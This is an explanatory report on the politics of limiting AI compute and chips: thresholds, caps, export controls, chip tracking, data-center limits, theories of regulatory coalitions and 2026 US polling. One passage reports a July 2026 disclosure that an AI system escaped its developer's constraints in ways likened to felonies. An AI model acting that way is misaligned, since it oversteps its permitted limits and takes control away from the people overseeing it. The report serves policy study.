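# Political coalitions and framing for preemptive limits on AI compute and hardware

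## What limits on AI compute and hardware would do

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from AI chips, processors built for large AI workloads, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Limits on compute and hardware are rules about how much computing may go into one model, who may buy the chips, what information the chips must provide about their location, and where anyone may build data centers. Governments already apply some of these rules, while others are only proposals. Some supporters of the proposed rules want them to be preemptive, meaning in force before the harm those supporters fear has occurred.

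A senator worried about China's army, a researcher worried about losing control of AI and a homeowner worried about electricity costs may all want restrictions on AI hardware. Whether they can support the same bill depends on what each restriction would do.

### Why chips are easier to regulate than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. Data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to a model, cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can recall the copies. Chips are physical goods with four properties that help regulators.

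AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia data-center chip, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. The chips are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off from it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and each has a rated speed. Their supply chain is also concentrated. In 2020, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs. A single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips.

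Detectability is the weakest of these claims. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, looking only for large sites, located the buildings that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced many more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a building doesn't reveal what its computers are doing.

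The bottlenecks in the supply chain remained in 2026, and Koopmanschap and Barten add another, the three firms that make high-bandwidth memory. China may be easing these bottlenecks. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece about the yearly US defense bill, a former congressman says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips within China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The figure comes from an opponent of new export controls and doesn't account for the chips' quality.

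Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could regulate compute. They do not recommend a particular policy, and their views on which policies would be desirable vary widely.

### Five instruments

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties, but it does not itself prohibit anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes it as a simple decision rule that gives extra scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. That quantity is usually the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, used to train a model. A threshold can also be set in dollars, as in California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which used a training cost of $100 million.

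According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, above which developers had to notify the government and share their safety tests. The order is no longer in force, but a draft federal bill of June 2026 uses the same threshold, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The bill would require companies above it with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports a law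 firm's view that these provisions draw on laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The 20,000-chip cluster described earlier can illustrate how a training run counts against these thresholds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips are idle much of the time until data arrives or other chips finish their work, so this example assumes that the cluster achieves 40% of its rated speed.

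- 20,000 chips × 10^15 operations × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second.
- Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that makes about 6.9 × 10^23 operations.
- Dividing each threshold by the daily total gives about 14.5 days to reach 10^25 and about 145 days to reach 10^26.

The same run would cross the European threshold after two weeks and the American one after nearly five months. The regulator has to rely on the total the developer reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no regime that independently verifies reported compute by technical means. Both thresholds also exclude the compute used to run a model after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a system that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a system that makes many attempts at each question.

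A compute cap is an amount of computing power that nobody may exceed. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide cap on training runs, which they call a Compute Pause Button. Governments would agree on the cap, and tamper-proof limits in the chips would enforce it. Registries would track each chip from factory to user, while production quotas and export rules would control the supply. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that much of the hardware has not been built yet.

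The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set a different kind of cap. It limited the total processing power that dozens of countries, including India, Israel and Poland, could accumulate from American chips without special authorization. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) likened it to wartime rationing. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

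Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending a product to certain countries or buyers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), by 2026 sellers needed licences to export these chips to about 40 countries and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. A Chinese company could still rent computing time on chips that someone else owned in a third country.

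A rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 addresses the gap. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this is equivalent to about 750 H100s. On the assumptions used above, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the export rule applies to far smaller operations than the training thresholds do. A foreign data center that starts serving a restricted customer on that scale may also need a new authorization for hardware it installed earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access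 to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Location verification checks that an exported chip is where its licence allows it to be. One method times a chip's reply to a message from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress against chip smuggling, would require security mechanisms of this general kind. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

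Engineers have proposed stronger controls for the same hardware, such as a remote off switch or a chip that stops working if it is part of too large a cluster. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI policy, says that nobody has tested such mechanisms at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the ones before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", though it represents chipmakers and has an interest in saying so.

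Limits on data-center construction work through land, permits and electricity. A large facility can cost billions of dollars and already needs a complicated set of permits and a power allocation, so local and state authorities often have a way to restrict construction. The bluntest limit is a moratorium, a temporary ban on building or expanding data centers, which the AI Data Center Moratorium Act would impose nationally. A moratorium would not stop the chips in existing data centers from running.

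| Instrument | What it restricts | Who bears the cost | Harm it is said to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Nothing directly; it attaches duties to large training runs | The largest AI developers | Dangerous models that regulators learn of too late |
| Compute cap | Training above a set amount, or a country's stock of chips | Frontier developers, chipmakers, countries under a quota | Loss of control over AI, mass-casualty misuse |
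| Export control | Sales, and now remote access, for certain countries and buyers | Chipmakers, foreign buyers, data centers that must vet customers | Military or technological gains by a rival state |
| Location verification and in-chip controls | Where, and possibly how, a chip can operate | Chipmakers and their customers | Smuggling; under a treaty, secret training runs |
| Data-center limits | New or larger facilities | Data-center builders, cloud companies, places that lose the investment | Higher bills, strain on land and power; for some supporters, faster AI progress |

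### Three aims that people confuse

Some supporters of limits want to slow frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) wherever anyone builds it. Others want to deny chips to a rival state, and many residents want to spare their community the burdens of a data center. Achieving one of these aims may not advance the others, even though news coverage can group them all as "limits on AI".

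A county that turns away a data center protects its residents, but AI development goes on as before if the company builds in the next state. Export controls leave American developers free to train models of any size, which some supporters of the controls want because their goal is to stay ahead of China. A worldwide cap would bind American companies too, so it is hard to win support for it from people whose main concern is staying ahead. A threshold alone serves none of the three aims, but it gives a government information and defines a category of companies that a later law could regulate more strictly.

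A global cap would need some of the same tools as export enforcement, including a chip registry of the kind used to catch smugglers. Al Ramiah and colleagues list export controls, chip tracking and location checks among the parts of their pause button. The Chip Security Act could therefore draw support both from people who want to slow AI and see it as a first step, and from people who favor American dominance and would oppose every step after it.

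### Harms already visible and harms only expected

People can dispute how much a data center adds to household electricity bills or how many smuggled chips reached China, but these disputes concern things that have happened or allegedly happened. Households receive electricity bills every month. Chip smuggling has led to investigations and, in December 2026, a televised Senate hearing at which, Eastland reports, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the company's compliance with export controls.

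Humans have not lost control of an AI system on a catastrophic scale, and no mass-casualty attack has happened that AI made possible. Limits meant to prevent these harms would therefore be preemptive in the full sense, and the case for them rests on tests, forecasts and argument.

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) accepts that regulators usually penalize bad behavior after the fact and that this is enough for many problems with AI, but makes an exception for harm too large to compensate for. Sastry and colleagues add a practical reason for acting in advance. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster, but running a single copy takes comparatively little compute, and thieves may steal the model or its developer may publish it. A limit on training could therefore come too late if it is imposed only after the damage appears.

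The boundary between the two kinds of harm can move. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped its constraints. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) likened the system's actions to a string of white-collar felonies. The incident was far from catastrophic, but it gave legislators an actual example of one part of the worry, a system acting outside its developer's control. The columnist complained that most people were treating it as a mistake to learn from, with no need for new rules.

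### Why a fixed number ages

The main technical objection to regulating compute is that algorithms improve. BlueDot Impact cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model of today with 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years, using only a tenth of the compute allowed by a cap set at 10^26. The rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at the top of that range a tenfold drop would take about seven months.

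This is a reason to lower the threshold over time, yet some proposals would raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relays advice to raise the European threshold to 10^26, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as meant to rise. The right direction depends on the regulator's aim. Developers have been using more and more compute for training, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models, and a regulator concerned only with the few most advanced has to raise it. But a given ability takes less compute to achieve over time, so a regulator who wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of circulation has to lower the threshold.

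Defenders of compute regulation have two replies. Heim and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep coming from the few actors with the most chips, as long as more compute still yields more capability. This addresses the risks from frontier models better than the risk that a cheaper model, two years behind, could help someone make a weapon. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that researchers need compute for the experiments that yield better algorithms, so restricting chips may also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the restriction less effective.

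Neither reply works for a cap that governments set once and never change. *The Closing Window* concedes that compute regulation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden facilities to fail well before then, while tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would still work. Lowering the cap also makes enforcement more expensive and means that more actors could violate it. A limit that at first affected a handful of very large companies would presumably extend to smaller firms and university laboratories, and each reduction would give more people a reason to oppose it.

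## What political theory predicts about support for early limits

Most theories in economics and political science about why some rules pass and others fail look at who gains and who loses from a rule, or at when people notice the problem behind it. Both approaches suggest that preemptive limits on AI chips would have weak support, because the costs would fall soon, on companies that know they would bear them, while the benefits would be spread across the public and might never be visible.

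### Few losers and many winners

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to advance it. Each member of a large group enjoys the result whether or not they helped, and one person's contribution is too small to change the outcome, so a self-interested member contributes nothing. This holds even if everyone agrees on the goal and how to reach it. In a small group, a member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify doing some of the work alone.

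Olson used this to explain the strength of business lobbies. Most industries contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, for example, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Large groups usually organize only under compulsion or when members get something that outsiders don't. American farmers joined their county Farm Bureau partly because members got priority access to a government-paid adviser, and the bureau's political power was a by-product.

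Chipmakers and frontier developers are few, and a compute cap is supposed to protect nearly everyone, so Olson's theory predicts that the companies will have the advantage. But Olson thought business loses much of its advantage on questions that divide the whole nation, because it then faces labor unions and other large organizations. He also thought his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups, which often have aims beyond their members' own interests. People who campaign against AI catastrophe may have more in common with those groups than with a trade association.

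Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 almost unanimously, which fits the theory poorly. In the standard application, as the political scientist Melnick sets it out, the theory predicts that lawmakers will neglect clean air because millions of people each gain a little from it while a few companies bear the cost.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a compute cap costs each of five firms $2 billion a year and is worth $100 a year to each of 130 million households.

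- Total cost: 5 × $2 billion = $10 billion a year.
- Total benefit: 130 million × $100 = $13 billion a year.
- Net gain from the cap: $3 billion a year.

Olson (2008) explains in the dictionary entry *collective action* that anyone who acts alone in a group of ten identical members receives a tenth of the benefit, and in a group of a million, a millionth. A firm that lobbies against the cap keeps a fifth of whatever the five firms save, so it profits if each dollar it spends saves the industry more than $5. A household that gives a dollar to the campaign for the cap would gain only if that dollar produced more than $130 million in total benefits.

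If the firms spend 1% of what the cap would cost them, or $100 million a year, all the households together could match that for 77 cents each. If only one household in a thousand pays, each contributor has to give about $769, more than seven times what the cap is worth to it. Contributors break even only if at least one household in 130 pays.

The firms may therefore defeat a cap that would leave the country $3 billion a year better off. They may also lose, since money doesn't always decide the outcome and the households include far more voters. But those voters threaten a legislator's seat only if they know how the legislator voted on the cap and care enough to base their own vote on it.

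A small number of people who care intensely could change the result most directly. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that size can help a group when the cost of what it wants doesn't rise with the number of people who benefit, because a larger group is more likely to contain enough rich and motivated members. A law costs about the same to pass whether it protects one million households or 130 million. A thousand donors giving $100,000 each would match the firms' entire budget. An existing organization, such as a union or a church, could also campaign for the cap without recruiting members from scratch.

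The companies' interests may also differ. If the cap hurt two of the five firms less than their rivals, those two might not lobby against it. Wansley (2015) argues that when powerful private interests oppose a rule that would benefit the public, its advocates should sometimes "fight fire with fire". A sixth company that stood to gain $1 billion a year from the cap would have a strong reason to lobby for it.

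### Four kinds of regulatory politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that regulated industries always get the rules they want. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or on many. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's 1982 review of the book, lists the four resulting types. The table adds familiar examples from a Stanford University teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, and a plausible match among limits on compute.

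| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's term | Familiar example | Possible match among compute limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications rules | A local ban that protects a data center's neighbors at its builder's expense |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing tax loopholes | A cap on training by the largest developers |
| Many | A few | Client politics | River and harbor projects | A moratorium that lets owners of existing data centers charge all their customers more |
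| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Increases in welfare | A worldwide slowdown that delays AI services for everyone |

The cap in the worked example belongs to entrepreneurial politics. Wilson thought such laws could pass if a skilled advocate stirred up an unorganized public, often by exposing a scandal or exploiting a crisis, and put the opponents on the defensive. His best-known example is Ralph Nader, whose campaign against unsafe cars preceded the US auto-safety law of 1966. The cap would need such an advocate, and the theory doesn't predict when one will appear.

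Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson classifies changes in policy. The AI industry as a whole therefore has no fixed place in the table, and revising a bill can change its type. For example, a cap that exempted university laboratories would remove one set of organized opponents.

DeLong also relays an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asks what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will get the benefits. AI is close to that case. Supporters of a cap can describe it as a burden on five rich companies that keeps everyone safer, while opponents can describe it as a tax on everyone's future medicines and wages. If neither side can prove its account, much depends on which one people hear and believe, which is why the experiments on wording discussed later matter.

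### Allies who want the same rule for different reasons

Many American states used to ban Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* turned this pairing into a general theory of regulation in 1983. Yandle had earlier reviewed proposed rules as a government economist and was surprised to find that industries sometimes wanted to keep regulations that cost them money.

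In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle claimed that social regulation lasts when both moral and commercial groups demand it. The moral group gives politicians a reason they can state in public, while the commercial group helps pay for the politics. The commercial group also cares more about the details. Bootleggers, for example, wanted to stop legal sales on Sundays, but a ban on Sunday drinking would have ruined their business. Yandle's later examples include the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which restricted logging on 320,000 acres to protect the northern spotted owl. Restrictions on federal land, however, closed more than five million acres to logging and pushed up the price of lumber. The company's profit for the first quarter of 1992 rose 81% from a year earlier.

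For compute limits, the commercial supporters might be firms that sell location-verification technology, owners of existing data centers, or a leading developer that could afford to meet safety requirements that its smaller rivals could not. The theory can fit almost any law, because nearly every law benefits some business. Yandle himself wrote that once people know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere. A fair test has to show that the business pushed for the rule and shaped its details, not just that it profited afterwards.

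*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), based on its author's experience under several US administrations, finds that the kind of moral argument that wins varies greatly between them. A case for limits based on child safety might therefore succeed under a president who dismisses one based on the risk of human extinction.

The political scientist Paul Sabatier argued that shared beliefs hold coalitions together more than material interests do. His advocacy coalition framework, published in 1988, defines a coalition as officials, researchers, journalists and interest groups who agree on what the problem is and roughly what government should do about it, and who coordinate over many years. They may compromise on details such as budgets or enforcement, but they rarely give up their central beliefs. Sabatier expected the two sides in a major dispute to stay much the same for about a decade, and he rejected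 the view that short-lived alliances of convenience dominate policy.

By that standard, a senator who wants to stay ahead of China and a researcher who wants AI to slow down do not belong to one coalition, even if both support chip tracking. Yandle would expect their joint support to help the law last, while Sabatier would expect them to split as soon as a bill applied to American training runs. Both could be right, because the chip-tracking law could stay in force after the two stopped working together.

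### Why prevention wins few votes

The $100 in the worked example could stand for a 1% chance each year of avoiding a $10,000 loss. A household would then see no benefit in most years, and it could never be sure that the cap had prevented anything. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward this kind of protection. They matched votes with federal disaster spending in the country's roughly 3,100 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their method follows each county over time and removes influences common to all counties in a given election, so lasting differences between counties cannot explain the results.

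Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes, even though each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over time. Federal spending followed voters' preferences, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

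Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president began and finished them within one term, so confusion about who deserved the credit probably doesn't explain their indifference. Larger projects didn't win more votes either. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded relief spending only when it went directly to individuals. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals directly, too little to tell whether voters would reward it in that form.

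A compute cap would not give voters any money, so this evidence suggests its sponsors should expect little gratitude. The comparison is imperfect because Healy and Malhotra studied public spending, whereas a cap restricts companies, and some voters may like seeing large companies restrained. They also didn't find that voters punish spending on preparedness. A legislator might therefore lose no votes by supporting a cap, but would gain none to offset the companies' anger.

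There are exceptions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government invested heavily in airport security, which travelers can see. Healy and Malhotra also describe Project Impact, a 1990s program that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Compared with the previous election, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because other differences between the counties could explain it.

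### What a disaster changes

Experts had long warned about weak levees in California's Central Valley. Voters approved $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds in November 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. The measure won 64% of the vote statewide and 67% in Los Angeles County, where most of the money would have no direct effect. Concern faded even in New Orleans. Healy and Malhotra report that 30% of residents ranked levee and pump repairs among their top two priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top rebuilding concern, though the two surveys used different measures.

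In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently. Officials may worry about a problem for years without an acceptable solution, while specialists refine solutions that no official wants yet. When an event or an election brings all three together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. Advocates often miss it if they start drafting a bill only after it opens.

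In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that either causes harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 of a system that had escaped its constraints could meet this definition.

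Birkland found that similar levels of attention can lead to different results. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and it passed a law in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez polluted the coast of Alaska. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant produced no comparable agreement. Opponents of nuclear power took the accident as proof of the danger, while defenders said the safety systems had contained it. An AI incident that hurts few people could divide legislators in the same way.

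This is a problem for anyone who wants a preemptive limit. An event bad enough to persuade everyone may be the harm the limit was meant to prevent, and after a near miss, people can still disagree about what nearly happened.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that governments can change a technology's course cheaply early in its life, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads.

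Under Olson's theory, the dilemma is political as well as technical. Each new data center adds investors, workers and local governments with something to lose from a limit, so the evidence of harm and the organized opposition may grow together. Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong, rather than bans on whatever governments don't understand. His advice could favor a reporting threshold or a temporary cap over a permanent ban, but it also counts against letting companies build so much that nobody can change course later.

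Supporters of acting early often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the moderate version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to go ahead with an activity to prove that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that regulation creates its own risks, so a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid the regulation along with the activity. Slow drug approval, for example, protects some patients while others die waiting. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. On this view, a cap on compute could delay medical research or help a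 hostile state catch up, and a precautionary government would have to count those dangers too. Opponents can therefore argue that a cap is dangerous without having to prove that AI is safe.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting precaution to cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. In such cases, he argues, it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle against catastrophe, as long as governments still weigh the costs.

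This reply makes precaution a coherent idea, but it does not settle the case for a cap. Experts do disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. But a patient who hopes that AI will help find a cure cares a great deal about the gains, and someone who fears a Chinese military lead thinks a cap could also lead to an unacceptable outcome. Supporters of a cap have to persuade such people that losing control of AI would be worse, or that an international agreement could remove the risk of falling behind.

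### Five predictions to test

1. Companies facing a limit will organize earlier and spend more than its supporters, and they will do best on technical provisions that few voters follow. Large donors or existing organizations that matched their spending would count against this prediction, although Oliver and Marwell's theory allows for it.

2. Polls will show more approval of early limits than elections do, because few people will choose a candidate over a harm that hasn't happened. Local fights over data centers should be the exception, since residents already feel the costs. If candidates regularly won or lost over frontier AI risk before any disaster, Healy and Malhotra's finding would not carry over to AI.

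3. The limits that become law will have commercial or national-security supporters as well as moral ones, and the details will suit those supporters. If Sabatier is right, allies with different beliefs will split when the next bill restricts something that one of them wants. A broad alliance that stayed together from export controls to a cap on American developers would contradict him.

4. Legislative activity will rise after visible incidents and fade within a year or two, and bills that already exist in draft will benefit most. Steady progress without an incident would be evidence against Kingdon and Birkland, as would a shocking incident that led to no new activity.

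5. Governments will have restricted earlier technologies more easily when few companies, workers or users depended on them. Strict controls on a profitable, widely used technology, adopted before it had caused obvious harm, would be the strongest evidence that waiting need not make limits politically impossible.

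## What opinion polls show

Many polls of Americans in 2025 and 2026 asked about limits on AI, and most respondents usually preferred caution. Most of the questions were about a data center near the respondent's home or the general pace of AI development. People who favor limits on either may not favor a compute cap. The polls don't measure opinion in Europe or China.

### Data centers near home

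Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,000 adults between 2 and 18 March 2026 and asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Of those surveyed, 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since the firm first asked in 2001.

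Other pollsters found less opposition at about the same time. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 65% opposition, while Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports 49% in the spring and 61% in the summer. Quinnipiac asked again in September. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) describes that poll, and JNS's *Trump approval ties lowest level in Quinnipiac polling* gives its dates and sample. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* covers an October CNBC poll that asked about a data center within 10 miles of home.

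| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Oppose | Support | Opposition by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | 1,330 adults | 49% | 21% | Not reported |
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 1,000 adults | 71% | 27% | Republicans 63%, independents 74%, Democrats 75% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | 65% | 24% | Majorities in every group |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 14% | Republicans 54%, independents 53%, Democrats 69% |
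| Quinnipiac, from WSHU | 24–27 September | 1,032 registered voters | Nearly 75% | Not reported | Republicans 55%, independents 76%, Democrats 85% |
| CNBC, from UA.News | 14–18 October | About 500 registered voters | 63% | 13% | Democrats 80% |

Different answer options probably explain most of the gap in March. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter of its summer sample did so. Gallup offered only four answers, two on each side. Among people who took a side, opposition that spring was similar across the polls, at 70% in Annenberg's, 72% in Gallup's and 73% in Quinnipiac's.

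Opposition then grew. By July, 81% of the people in Annenberg's poll who took a side opposed a local data center. TechRadar (2026) reports that in a poll for the data firm Heatmap Pro, the share of voters who would strongly support one fell from 13% to 4% in the year to August. A Pew Research Center survey found in September that 60% of Americans were not comfortable with one nearby, and Marketplace's *Can data centers ever be "good neighbors"?* (2026) reports that concern had risen in every demographic group since the start of the year.

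By contrast, the share of people who said the government had done too little to regulate AI did not change significantly between Annenberg's two surveys. It was about two-thirds in both. People who used AI heavily were less pessimistic about its effect on the country than people who never used it, but they opposed local data centers almost as often (60% compared with 64%). A campaign to slow frontier AI therefore can't count on support from everyone who has come to oppose data centers.

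Opponents of data centers give mostly local reasons. In a follow-up web survey in April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers consume, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills, and a similar share mentioned the quality of life in their area. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself. When Quinnipiac University read out a list of three reasons, 72% of opponents said electricity costs were one of theirs, which suggests that many people agree with a reason they would not have raised themselves.

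Republicans also object less to data centers outside their own area. In early September, the New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters about building AI data centers "in the U.S.", without mentioning the voters' own area. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 61% were opposed, but that Donald Trump's 2024 voters were split, with 49% in favor and 47% against.

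In the same poll, 56% favored limits on data centers, while only 38% supported a total ban on further construction. Local bans look more popular. In New Jersey, 56% of registered voters would support a ban in their own town and 22% would oppose it (Blackburn, 2026, *The majority of N.J. voters don't want data centers in their towns*). The comparison is rough because the New Jersey sample leaned Democratic, with 231 Democrats and 148 Republicans among its 642 respondents (Stockton Polling Institute, 2026, *AI and Data Centers*). Still, Gallup's 71% probably includes many people who don't support a national moratorium and only want data centers built elsewhere.

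### Safety, speed and China

A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on American technological competitiveness, found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% put speed first. Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans and independents. The question didn't name any particular rule, so a person worried about stolen passwords could give the same answer as one worried about losing control of AI.

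Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found slightly more support a year later. In that poll, 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not.

Opponents of strict AI rules often warn that China would take the lead. Between 3 and 7 April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, but gives no percentages. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, though more of them favored regulation than opposed it.

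RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Of those surveyed, 37% gave it a 10 and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND concludes that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win. But the question included no tradeoffs, and people can rate many goals highly when they don't have to choose between them.

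Polls that ask about several goals at once better show how the public ranks them. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competition with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). A survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, produced the same ranking. Jones (2026) points out in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that AI threatens the jobs of the campaign's members, so the campaign had an interest in the result.

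Many Americans want to put AI safety first and also compete with China. Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report on Quinnipiac's September poll, reports that 81% put safety above staying ahead in innovation and that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. The two figures add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently want to compete with China and still reject some ways of doing so.

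Support for pausing AI development varies with political affiliation. In CNBC's October poll, 1,000 registered voters chose between pausing advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules and continuing development to avoid falling behind China. Overall, 52% chose the pause and 32% chose to continue. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, however, about 55% wanted to continue and 27% to pause, according to UA.News.

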